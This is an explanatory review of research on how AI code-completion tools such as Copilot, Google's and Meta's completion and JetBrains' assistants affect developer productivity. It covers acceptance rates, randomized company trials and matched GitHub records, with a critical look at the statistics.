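| | Finishes words | Suggests lines |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions displayed | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 60 | 20 |
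| Characters in each | 4 | 40 |
| Typing time saved | 60 s | 200 s |
| Reading time | 90 s | 90 s |
| Correction time | 0 s | 80 s |
| Total | 30 s lost | 30 s saved |

The tool that finishes words has three times the acceptance rate of the other tool, and all of its accepted text is kept, but the programmer loses half a minute by using it. The other tool has the higher share of characters, supplying 800 instead of 240. That measure can also mislead, because it is taken at acceptance. It would stay the same if each line needed six seconds of correction, even though the programmer would then lose 10 seconds overall.

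### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub looked for the logged measure that best matches how productive people feel. In early 2022 they sent a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's technical preview, which offered only completion. They linked 2,047 replies to about four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score.

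Users accepted 27% of suggestions on average, and acceptance rate tracked the score better than any other measure. The correlation was still only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Acceptance rate therefore accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences between people's scores. Adding the number of suggestions or accepted characters per hour improved the prediction slightly.

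Retention did worse than acceptance, and retention after ten minutes did worse than after 30 seconds. The researchers suggest that people soon see accepted code as just part of the program and no longer connect later changes with Copilot.

This makes acceptance rate a fair guide to whether people like a tool, but a much weaker guide to their speed, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who already likes Copilot may accept its suggestions more readily. Acceptance also varied with the programming language and even the time of day, so two teams with the same tool could have different rates for reasons unrelated to its quality.

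### Google's figures from 2022 to 2025

Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, compared more than 10,000 Google staff who had model completion with a control group over three months. With single-line completion, the time between builds and tests fell by 6%. A build turns source code into a program that can run. About 3% of new code, measured in characters, came from accepted suggestions.

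Google's tool combined a language model with the analysis behind name completion. The model moved likely names up the usual completion list, and the analysis checked the model's longer suggestions for invented names and wrong types. In the language Go, about 8% of suggestions would not have compiled, and the checks removed 80% of those. In the first six weeks with these checks, acceptance of single-line suggestions rose 1.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without them. Tabachnyk and Nikolov think programmers came to trust the suggestions more.

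The 6% difference is surprisingly large, because single-line suggestions supplied only 2.6% of the code. Typing is just part of what programmers do between builds, so less typing can't explain the whole difference. Programmers may also have spent less time thinking and looking things up, and the reordered name lists may have helped. The difference could also be due to chance, since the result reached only a 90% confidence level, below the usual 95%. Google later removed a claim about fewer context switches from the same post because it couldn't confirm the claim with statistical significance.

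A shorter time between builds also doesn't guarantee that people finish sooner, because a programmer who has to run the tests twice as often to repair a suggestion would have shorter intervals too.

Google's later figures are much higher. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that completion supplied half of all characters. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, gave figures for four weeks in March 2025, with two versions of the share:

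| Date | Acceptance rate | Characters per accepted suggestion | Share of characters from completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022, single-line | 25% | 21 | 2.6% |
| July 2022, multi-line | 34% | 73 | 0.6% |
| June 2024 | 37% | Not reported | 50%, leaving out pasted text |
| March 2025 | 45% | 62 | 70.6% leaving out pasted text, 28.7% including it |

The two shares for March 2025 describe the same code, and together they imply that for every 100 new characters, about 29 came from completion, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Even this count excludes pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. Whether a company can say that AI writes most of its code may therefore depend on whether it counts pasted text.

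These shares also count characters at the moment of acceptance. *Smart Paste* (2025), on Google's tool for adjusting pasted code, reports that 54% of the characters from ordinary completion were still in the file after 30 minutes, compared with 58% of those added by the paste tool. Programmers also delete a lot of what they type by hand, so we can't tell from the 54% how much of the finished program came from completion without a matching figure for typed code.

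Part of the rise came from better use of the same model. Google started to reuse the model's earlier responses as people kept typing, much as Visual Studio Code does. With this change, acceptance rose by 17% and the share of characters written by completion rose by 41%. In a separate randomized test with more than 2,500 people per group, Google put more of the surrounding code into the prompt. The median delay rose by 46% and 5% fewer suggestions appeared, but acceptance rose by 5% and the share of characters by 11%.

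Tabachnyk and colleagues call both measures proxies for productivity. They estimated how another tool, which rewrites code in response to a written request, affected the number of finished changes. They couldn't use the same method for completion because it appears automatically, so programmers don't each choose when to start using it.

### One line or a whole block

The closest test of whether long suggestions differ from short ones comes from Meta, whose tool CodeCompose at first completed only the current line. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that CodeCompose showed developers 4.5 million suggestions and supplied 8% of its users' code. Meta began adding multi-line suggestions in June 2023, as Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues describe in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024).

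Early users complained that these suggestions pushed their existing code up and down the screen, so Meta limited where multi-line suggestions could appear. A programmer who has just typed the signature of `median` can get the whole body, because the cursor is at the start of a new block. In the middle of an existing body, the tool suggests one line at most. It also cuts off each suggestion at the end of the current block, so the suggestion can't continue into the next function. Before Meta made the model stop early, this cutting discarded 54% of the characters the model generated.

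Longer suggestions also took longer to appear. Many programmers were typing again before a block arrived, and the number of suggestions they saw fell sharply after the June release. Meta added a spinning symbol to show that a block was coming and made the model's servers faster. By the end of August, the number of suggestions on screen had nearly recovered.

| | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
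| Acceptance rate | 29% | 29% |
| Share of suggestions displayed | 84% | 16% |
| Share of accepted characters | 58% | 42% |
| Median delay, before and after the speedups | 440 ms, then 280 ms | 2,000 ms, then 750 ms |
| Keystrokes saved before the June release | 9% | None |
| Keystrokes saved after it | 8% | 5% |
| Keystrokes saved with a newer model | 10% | 7% |

Since the acceptance rates are equal, the shares imply that an accepted block was on average nearly four times as long as an accepted line. Adding blocks at first reduced the keystroke savings from single lines by only one percentage point. Total keystroke savings rose from 9% to 17%, but half of that rise came with the newer model. Meta calculates savings by dividing accepted characters by typed ones, so 17% means 17 accepted characters for every 100 typed.

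The equal acceptance rates don't show that a block is as good as a line in the same place, because blocks appeared only where a long suggestion is most likely to be useful, such as after a new signature. Programmers may also accept a block for its first few lines. One Meta engineer wrote that these were often quite good, but that the suggestion then became "a bit too ambitious" and continued with unwanted code. Dunay and colleagues didn't measure retention or how long people took to finish their work. In the break-even formula, they measured *a* and part of *s*, but not *c* or *r*.

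Fewer than 0.1% of users turned off multi-line suggestions. This suggests most people didn't find them very annoying, although many users never change a default setting.

Meta's tests also show that acceptance rate can fall when programmers use a tool more. One speedup cut the median time to generate a suggestion by 29%. Programmers then saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, but the acceptance rate dropped by 1%. The researchers suspect that the faster tool more often made suggestions when people were unlikely to want one, such as one keystroke after rejecting another. JetBrains's display filters raised the acceptance rate, but completion's share of the code appeared to fall. In a test of next-edit suggestions in *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a faster model raised accepted lines per user by 9.6%, while the acceptance rate stayed similar.

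In other tools' logs, programmers also accepted longer suggestions about as often as short ones, or more often. At Google in 2022, they accepted 34% of multi-line suggestions and 25% of single-line ones. *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, Schrijver's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that acceptance rose slightly with length for JetBrains AI Assistant, but the groups of longer suggestions were small. In all these cases the tool chose when to offer more than one line, so the rates don't compare short and long suggestions at the same point in the code.

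Autocomplete models can write whole functions, but in daily use they mostly complete single lines. In a two-week test reported in *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning* (2024), with about 350,000 suggestions per model, 86% of completions were single lines, 9% were two to five lines and 5% were longer. Additional training raised acceptance and retention, especially for completions of two to five lines.

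### Two years of users and non-users

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, studied changes in people's other habits that acceptance data can't show. They analyzed nearly 152 million events from JetBrains's editors between October 2022 and October 2024, comparing 400 people who used JetBrains AI Assistant at least monthly from April 2024 with 400 who never used it. The assistant combines completion with chat and other features, so the study doesn't isolate completion. The researchers also surveyed 62 professionals who had used AI tools for coding.

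For each of five dimensions they chose an event that the logs could count, and estimated how much each person's monthly count changed from one month to the next:

| Dimension | What the researchers counted | AI users, per month | Non-users, per month | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Code quality | Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | 48% better code, 10% worse |
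| Editing | Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% more editing, 7% less |
| Reuse | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% more outside code, 19% less |
| Context switching | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% more switching, 21% less |

Typed characters are an odd measure of productivity for a completion tool, which should reduce typing if it only replaces keystrokes. AI users may have typed more because they took on more work, but they may also have spent more time rewriting. For every 100 characters of growth in typing, their deletions grew by about 17, compared with 10 for non-users. That fits the recordings, in which people often accepted code and then edited it.

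The other measures are hard to interpret too. Fewer debugging sessions could mean fewer mistakes or less checking. Completion gives people little reason to paste code from elsewhere, so the additional pastes more likely came from a chatbot or a web page. Many survey respondents hadn't noticed a change in their habits, but they were a different group and used a variety of tools.

The study also can't show that the assistant caused the differences. Sergeyuk and colleagues accept that they can't separate its effect from differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't. AI users were more active in general, and people with growing workloads may have been keener to try it. Each trend covers the full two years, including months before some people started using the assistant, so it doesn't compare their work before and after they started. Some people counted as non-users may have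 used ChatGPT in a browser or another company's tool.

Schrijver's thesis covers more people, 26,000 users of 13 JetBrains editors, and includes a group that used only AI completion. Their tool was Full Line Code Completion, a small model that runs on the programmer's own computer and suggests one line at a time. Others used AI Assistant, both tools, another company's tool or none.

People with a language model had longer sessions and 10% to 30% more typing actions per hour than those without one. The increase was largest in the group with completion alone, though that group was fairly small. The most common sequences of actions barely differed between groups, but these were mainly typing and editing, so they wouldn't show a change in a rarer habit, such as writing a comment as a prompt.

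Overall, people with JetBrains's AI tools ran their code less often per hour. Schrijver used these runs as a rough measure of testing, because the logs didn't distinguish tests from other runs. In the professional edition of PyCharm, an editor for Python, people without a model ran their code about 11 times an hour, while users of AI Assistant ran theirs between 7 and 7.5 times. But in the Rust editor, most groups were within 5% of each other, and in the web development editor, people with a model ran their code at least as often as people without one.

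One possible reason for the fall is that people trust suggested code too much to test it. Or they may spend more of each hour correcting suggestions, or accept suggestions so short that they see little need for a test. The groups chose their own tools, and their work may already have differed. Schrijver considers misplaced trust the most likely explanation, but the logs can't confirm it.

### Completion beside coding agents in 2026

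In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers from May to July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. These figures don't measure whether completion use has declined, because someone who uses an agent every day may still use completion every day.

InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026) reports Cursor's own data on how many people use Tab, its model completion, and how many use its agents. In March 2025, Tab had 2.5 times as many users as the agents. By the spring of 2026, the agents had twice as many users as Tab. This fivefold change in the ratio could have come entirely from growth in agent users, and the data doesn't show how much people used either tool.

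A reply on Cursor's forum, under the question *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, described Tab as essential for careful local edits and said that most users use both Tab and agents. This is hard to reconcile with the published ratio of two agent users to every Tab user. At that ratio, at most half of all users can use both, even if every Tab user also uses agents. The two statements may be based on different periods or definitions of a user. Cursor also publishes an index of AI edits per developer, which has nearly tripled since the first week of January, but the index doesn't separate Tab's edits from those of agents.

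VS Code made 61 billion model requests for Copilot over 90 days, or nearly 700 million a day. Far fewer will have ended in accepted code. De Moor and colleagues report that programmers at JetBrains see about a third of the completions the model generates and accept about 30% of those, or roughly one in ten of all those generated. At that rate, Copilot's users would accept some 60 to 70 million suggestions a day.

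## Randomised trials inside companies

A company can measure the effect of a completion tool by offering it to a random selection of its developers and then counting how much everyone produces in their ordinary work. Random selection separates the tool's effect from the differences between people who choose it and people who don't, which logs can't do.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three such trials of GitHub Copilot in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They describe the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 as an autocomplete tool, so the trials tested completion rather than chat or agents. But ChatGPT came out during the first trial, and developers in either group may have used it.

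| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September and October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746, mostly in the US | 320, in Southeast Asia | 3,054 |
| Who could use Copilot | A random half | A random 61% | Everyone in the end, but teams got it in random order over six weeks |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers' urging | None beyond the invitation |
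| Pull requests per developer per week beforehand | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

The researchers' sample was 4,867 developers, after they removed people who had left, weren't software developers or had started early. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Two of the six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### From an offer to an effect on adopters

Most developers at Microsoft ignored the offer at first. Only 8.5% of those who received the email signed up in the first two weeks.

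Comparing the people who signed up with everyone else would throw away the benefit of the random offer, because someone who signs up may also be keener or busier. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't is fair, but it dilutes the effect, since most of the first group isn't using the tool. Researchers undo the dilution with a division:

effect on adopters = effect of the offer ÷ additional share of people who adopted because of it

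This assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.91%, which Cui and colleagues convert into a 22.19% effect on adopters. This implies that take-up averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the group with the offer (3.91/22.19).

The division also enlarges the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error was 3.83 percentage points for the effect of the offer and 22.02 for the effect on adopters, as large as the estimated effect on adopters itself.

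If Copilot raises an adopter's output by 26%, the average for the whole group rises by 11% with 42.5% take-up, but by only 2.2% with 8.5% take-up. The second effect is a fifth as large, so it takes about 25 times as many people to detect. Pull requests also vary a lot from week to week, which makes any effect harder to detect. Microsoft's developers completed at least one pull request in only 37% of weeks.

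Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks. But people in the comparison group were starting to ask for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, so the groups differed widely in take-up for only a month or two. Such trials have since become harder to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found.

Cui and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to weeks in which take-up differed more between the groups, which is sensible because a week in which both groups use Copilot equally provides no information about its effect. But without the weights, the combined estimate for pull requests falls from 26% to 19% and is no longer statistically significant. The results in an early preview, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, were likewise significant only with weighting. The researchers had also not committed to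 a method in advance. The entry in a public trial registry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), recorded the design more than nine months after the last trial ended.

### About a quarter more pull requests, with a wide margin

These are the combined estimates for adopters:

| Measure | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +26.08% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% |
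| Commits | +13.55% | 10.0 | −6% to +33% |
| Builds | +38.38% | 12.55 | +14% to +63% |

The estimated increase in pull requests is 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The trials are therefore decent evidence that Copilot raised output, but poor evidence of how much. A team might hardly notice a 6% gain, while a 46% gain would be like adding nearly one developer for every two already on the team.

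The separate estimates are less certain still (standard errors in brackets):

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +27.4% (12.9) | +17.9% (18.7) | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Commits | +18.3% (11.3) | −4.5% (21.9) | No data |
| Builds | +23.2% (14.2) | +92.4% (26.8) | No data |
| Share of builds that succeeded | −1.3% (4.2) | −17.4% (7.1) | No data |

Chance alone could easily produce the spread from 18% to 54% for pull requests, but the companies do seem to differ on builds.

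The combined estimate of 26% covers 4,867 developers but mainly reflects the result at Microsoft, because each company's weight depends on its standard error. Based on the figures above, Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer only 6%, though the manufacturer employed over 60% of the developers. Its last teams got the tool just six weeks after its first, which left little time for a difference to appear.

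Developers at Microsoft who adopted the tool completed about one more pull request every four weeks. At Accenture, where pull requests change a client's live code and go through several stages of review, the estimated increase was about one a year.

### Reasons to suspect a smaller gain

Cui and colleagues also made a comparison that ignored the random offers. They measured how each developer's output changed after first using Copilot, relative to co-workers over the same weeks. By this method, pull requests rose by only 6.24% (standard error 1.72).

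That estimate is much more precise but less trustworthy, because people choose when to start using Copilot. Someone might try it at the beginning of a big project, or during a quiet month. The bias doesn't seem to go in one direction. This method gave a lower figure than the random offers at Microsoft (8% against 27%) and a much higher figure at Accenture (53% against 18%). The estimate also covers everyone who ever adopted Copilot, not just people who did so because of the offer. The interval from the random offers just includes 6.24%, so the two results could both be right.

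A fourth trial began at Accenture in April 2023. The company laid off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants, and abandoned the trial. Nobody kept full records of who used Copilot, so the researchers assumed that no one in the comparison group had started before October. They estimated from the 204 remaining developers that adopters completed 39% fewer pull requests, but the standard error was 37, so this result is very weak evidence on its own. Including it lowers the combined estimate to a 21.34% increase (standard error 9.92), with an interval from 2% to 41%.

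Leaving out a trial with such poor data is defensible, but its result was the only negative one, and Cui and colleagues deserve credit for reporting it.

Pull requests are also an imperfect measure, since people may split their work into smaller requests. The researchers argue, however, that a company's conventions keep the size of requests fairly stable.

Even 26% is well below the laboratory result in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, where programmers needed 55.8% less time. Part of the reason is that developers do much besides coding, which took up 21% of their time in one study of working developers. If each pull request still needs the same amount of other work, cutting coding time by 55.8% would raise output by about 13%, and eliminating it entirely would raise output by only 27%. On that assumption, an effect of 26% is surprisingly large. It is more plausible if Copilot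 also saved developers time on looking things up, or if they spent more of the day coding because of it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call their own estimates for autocomplete consistent with the earlier trials. However, two of the three also worked on those trials, and many different estimates would be consistent with an interval this wide.

### Who tried Copilot and who gained

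Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried Copilot, even though it was free and worked inside the editor they already used. Cui and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence about why. In the summer of 2023, Butler, Suh and colleagues asked engineers at a large software company why they hadn't tried it, and reported the answers in *Dear Diary*. The most common reason was lack of time (17% of answers), followed by doubt that it would work well (12%). Another 6% didn't want to pay for it, although their company was already paying.

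The trials can't show how Copilot would have affected people who were offered it but didn't use it. They might have gained less than those who did, if they judged correctly that it didn't suit their work. Or they might not have read the email offering it.

At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers were more likely to try Copilot and seemed to gain more from it. "Newer" here means below the median time at the company, which was between two and four years:

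| | Ever tried Copilot | Change in adopters' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Newer to the company | 81.6% | +39% |
| Longer at the company | 72.1% | +13% |
| Junior level | 79.2% | +40% |
| Senior level | 74.4% | +7% |

The differences in take-up are statistically significant, but the differences in gains are not (*p* = 0.21 for time at the company and 0.13 for level). Commits and builds follow the same pattern, but they add limited support because all three counts come from the same people in the same weeks.

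The effect of being offered Copilot did differ significantly, at +15% for newer developers and −5% for the others. Higher take-up among newer developers explains some of that gap, but it can't turn a gain into a loss, so either chance played a part or some experienced developers did worse with Copilot.

An "adopter" here is anyone who used Copilot at least once, even if they stopped using it a week later. Longer-serving developers stopped more often, which would also shrink their measured gain. This difference isn't visible in acceptance rates, which were 24.3% of suggestions for longer-serving developers and 25.4% for newer colleagues.

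### Do more builds mean more trial and error?

Builds rose more than pull requests in the combined results. A build can be a sign of progress, but Cui and colleagues note that a programmer may also accept a suggestion without reading it closely and build the program to find out whether it works.

If programmers worked that way, they would need more builds for each pull request, and a larger share of their builds would fail. Both happened at Accenture, where builds per pull request rose by about 63% (calculated from the increases in builds and pull requests) and the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17.4%, from about 51% to 42%. At Microsoft, builds per pull request hardly changed, and the success rate fell by 1.3%, well within the margin of error.

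So trial and error plausibly explains the results at Accenture but not at Microsoft. It isn't proven at Accenture either, since the estimates are noisy and the developers with Copilot had been making over 40% more commits than the others before the trial began. Frequent builds aren't necessarily bad, because a failed build is an easy way to catch a name that Copilot invented.

GitHub's *Research* (2024), a post about a randomized trial at Accenture, was much more positive. It reported 84% more successful builds and presented this as a sign of better code. But the number of successful builds can rise while quality falls. Cui and colleagues' estimates imply that for every 100 builds developers would have run without Copilot, with 51 succeeding and 49 failing, adopters ran about 192, with 81 succeeding and 111 failing. Successes rose by 59%, while failures more than doubled.

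The researchers also had code review records for Microsoft. The average share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from 60% to 66%. This is mildly encouraging, though reviewers may also approve more readily if requests are smaller or if they have more to review. Comments per request rose by 23% and the time to merge fell by 7%, but both changes were smaller than their standard errors. None of these measures would detect faults that reviewers missed.

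### Three weeks of diaries

After their survey, Butler and colleagues ran a randomised trial on engineers who hadn't used Copilot regularly. One group got Copilot for three weeks, and another agreed to avoid AI coding tools. The researchers asked everyone to fill in a short diary at the end of each working day, and participants completed an average of about eight each. Some participants used Copilot's chat, so the trial didn't test completion alone.

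Among the people with Copilot, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, presumably out of 5, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly. These averages may be somewhat too high, because they leave out the roughly one quarter of the group who never used Copilot during the trial, some of whom may have had a low opinion of it.

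The company's logs showed no significant change in the amount of code, the number of pull requests or the time spent in the editor. The trial could have missed a real effect on output, because the final groups had only 35 people with Copilot and 29 without. If their pull requests varied as much as those in the Microsoft trial, the margin of error after three weeks would be around 50% in either direction, large enough to hide an effect of 26%. Many participants also had days with no coding because of meetings, planning or holidays.

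The contrast shows how quickly people can come to like a tool, before anyone can measure its effect on their output. In the closing survey, most comments about changes in working habits were positive, and saving time was the most common theme.

In the diaries, one engineer who mostly got completions a line at a time described being thrilled when Copilot produced an entire function body that looked roughly right. The engineer wrote that the excitement "was replaced with a sigh" after finding that some property names didn't exist and others were real but the wrong ones. The engineer found such errors harder to spot in finished code than while typing.

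The same engineer became more aware of badly named variables in the company's code and more eager to avoid adding others. Another had started writing more explicit code so that the AI would make better suggestions.

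## Records of commits, pull requests and releases

The company trials followed developers' work only as far as the pull request, so they can't show whether the extra code ended up in published software. GitHub's public records also include the dates of each project's releases, and they cover many more developers than any trial. But nobody assigned Copilot to these developers at random, so researchers need another way to make a fair comparison.

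### Copilot users and their matches from a year earlier

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, published in May 2026, Demirer and colleagues studied people who subscribed to Copilot between June 21 and December 26, 2022. Copilot offered only autocomplete that year, so this is one of the few large studies of completion alone. The subscription dates came from Microsoft and the activity data from GitHub's public records. About 14,000 subscribers were active enough to include.

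The researchers matched each subscriber with a developer from a year earlier. For someone who signed up in the second week of August 2022, they looked for people who made at least one commit and one pull request in the second week of August 2021 and had been active at least 11 weeks before that. They chose the candidate whose commit count over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the subscriber's, and used each match only once.

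The researchers used comparison data from a year earlier for two reasons. Developers who seem not to use AI may be using it without leaving a public trace, and people who passed up Copilot in 2022 may have been less ambitious than those who paid for it. Using the earlier year largely solves the first problem but not the second, because the researchers chose the matches from people who never adopted any of the tools in the study.

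The researchers divided each person's weekly activity by that person's average over the 11 weeks before the sign-up date. Suppose a subscriber goes from 4 commits a week to 6, while the match goes from 4 to 4.4. The subscriber is at 150% of the earlier level and the match at 110%, so the estimated effect is 40 percentage points. They averaged these differences over all the pairs.

Subscribers and their matches made similar numbers of commits, with medians of 4.45 and 4.09 a week. They differed more on other measures, such as lines changed, where the weekly median before the sign-up date was 2,163 for subscribers and 838 for their matches. But the two groups' activity was changing in parallel before that date, as this method requires.

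### From lines of code to releases

Signing up came with a burst of activity. Commits were 87% higher in the first week after it, 61% higher on average over weeks 1 to 10, and 36% higher over weeks 21 to 30. The researchers prefer the last figure because the early ones may reflect people trying out a new tool. These are the effects in weeks 21 to 30:

| What the researchers counted | Change | Standard error | Subscribers in the estimate |
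|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added or deleted | +228% | 17.6 | 13,899 |
| Files changed | +51% | 4.5 | 13,914 |
| Commits | +36% | 2.9 | 14,026 |
| Pull requests | +11% | 2.7 | 10,427 |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | 1.7 | 13,920 |
| Releases | +10% | 4.1 | 3,522 |

The gain in releases is less than a third of the gain in commits, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 18%.

Coding agents that work alongside the developer increased the amount of code much more, with lines up 741% and commits up 109%, but releases rose by only 20%. Agents that work unattended added further commits equal to about 34% of their users' previous number, and the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases.

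The 36% increase in commits is an average of each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely commits counts as much as someone who commits all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55%, but together they made only 12% more commits. This matters because commits rose by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% among the most active.

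The least active quarter made about 0.9 commits a week before subscribing, so an 85% increase is less than one extra commit. The most active made about 24, so a 21% increase is about five. In raw counts, Copilot users made roughly 3.5 more commits a week, compared with about 18 before they subscribed. This increase of about 20% is a better guide to how much Copilot might raise a team's total output.

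The 11% increase in pull requests is compatible with the company trials' estimate of 26%, which had a wide margin of error. But pull requests rose much less than commits here, whereas in the trials they rose more. That difference could be due to chance, but the trials don't support the idea that gains are smaller for pull requests than for commits.

### A model of why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an old idea in economics, that the weakest link in a chain of production limits the final output. Each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Somebody has to fit new lines into the right files, decide which changes belong together in a commit, review the pull request and prepare the release. Completion supplies code but does none of this other work. If a team writes twice as much code but has the same number of hours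 for review, it won't merge twice as many pull requests.

In the researchers' model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by the factor

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how heavily a stage depends on the output of the stage before it. If *θ* is 0.75, a 1% increase in that output raises the stage's own output by about 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. When *σ* is close to zero, code and effort are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, but when it is large, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

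The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. The formula becomes

[0.75 · *A*^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Lines of code rose by 228%, so *A* starts at 3.28. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028, so the bracket is 0.021 + 0.25 = 0.271. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a predicted increase of 54% in files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as the new *A* gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down the chain. The last column starts from an unlimited amount of code instead:

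| Stage | Measured effect | Model, starting from +228% | Model, with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

The model's predictions are close at most stages but too high for pull requests. Most of the drop occurs at the first step, from a 228% increase in lines to about 50% in files, which is why the fitted *σ* is so low. With *σ* at 1 and the same *θ*, the formula would predict increases of 144% in files and 33% in releases.

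The last column is calculated from the formula. In the model, a completion tool that wrote unlimited code instantly would raise releases by only about 9%, because the human work at the other stages would then be the limit.

Six numbers are limited evidence for these conclusions. Demirer and colleagues chose *θ* and *σ* to match the same five effects that the table compares with the model, so the close fit isn't an independent test. They also used the same values for every stage, although saving a commit takes seconds and reviewing a pull request can take hours. The model holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time on reviews. The researchers call the model highly stylized and treat its values as suggestive.

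### Did Copilot cause the increase?

If people subscribed to Copilot just as they started a big project, the study would wrongly credit Copilot with code they would have written anyway. The matching partly addresses this, since the people used for comparison were also active in the equivalent week. But paying for a new tool is probably a stronger sign of planned work than making one pull request.

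To find out how much this matters, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any computer. If people who adopt these tools also seem to become more productive, the method is probably picking up something other than AI. These are the effects after 21 to 30 weeks, with standard errors in brackets:

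| | Copilot autocomplete | GitHub Pro | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | +228% (17.6) | +179% (80.9) | +183% (31.2) |
| Files | +51% (4.5) | +26% (15.5) | +68% (6.4) |
| Commits | +36% (2.9) | +14% (10.9) | +23% (3.8) |
| Pull requests | +11% (2.7) | −23% (15.0) | +22% (3.8) |
| Repositories | +14% (1.7) | +4% (6.0) | +4% (1.5) |
| Releases | +10% (4.1) | +8% (15.2) | +12% (4.7) |

Demirer and colleagues write that these two tools have much smaller effects than AI tools at every stage, which is true of coding agents but not of autocomplete. Docker users had larger gains than Copilot users in files, pull requests and releases, and their gains in lines were not much smaller. Copilot users had clearly larger gains only in commits and repositories.

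Docker isn't a perfect comparison, because it may actually make developers more productive. The researchers therefore treat its 23% effect as an upper limit on what busy spells could explain. If busy spells explain all of that effect, and they affect Copilot users equally, Copilot itself raised commits by about 13%.

GitHub Pro is a fairer comparison, since its subscribers signed up in the same year and the researchers matched them in the same way. Subtracting the estimated 14% gain for Pro would leave about 22% for Copilot. But the Pro estimate is based on only 1,183 subscribers and has an interval of −7% to 36%, so Pro subscribers may have gained as much as Copilot users.

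Copilot probably raised commits, but perhaps by much less than 36%. The comparison shows no clear effect on releases, since Copilot's 10% lies between the figures for the two other tools.

The comparison also weakens the case for the stage-by-stage model. Docker doesn't write code, yet its effects shrink along the chain too. Starting from Docker's 183%, the formula predicts increases of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, and the measured increases were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. The fit is looser than for Copilot but surprisingly good for a tool the model wasn't meant to describe. Some of the shrinkage may come from how the study measures each stage rather than from a shortage of human effort.

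#### Chatbots

The study's data include weeks after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, although the researchers used only subscriptions from 2022 to keep chatbots out of the results. The data end on February 6, 2023, so only people who subscribed by mid-September have any data for week 21 or later, and their weeks 21 to 30 fall between mid-November and early February. People who were quick to pay for Copilot were probably also quick to try ChatGPT, whereas their matches' weeks fell a year earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

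The spread of ChatGPT that winter doesn't seem to have made much difference, though. Among people who subscribed to Copilot in the first three weeks after its launch, the effect on commits didn't rise as more people started using ChatGPT.

#### Public projects only

The study counts only work in public repositories, while most companies keep their code private. A developer who uses Copilot mainly at work could gain a lot without any of it appearing in the data. And someone who starts a public side project when they start using Copilot would look more productive than they are.

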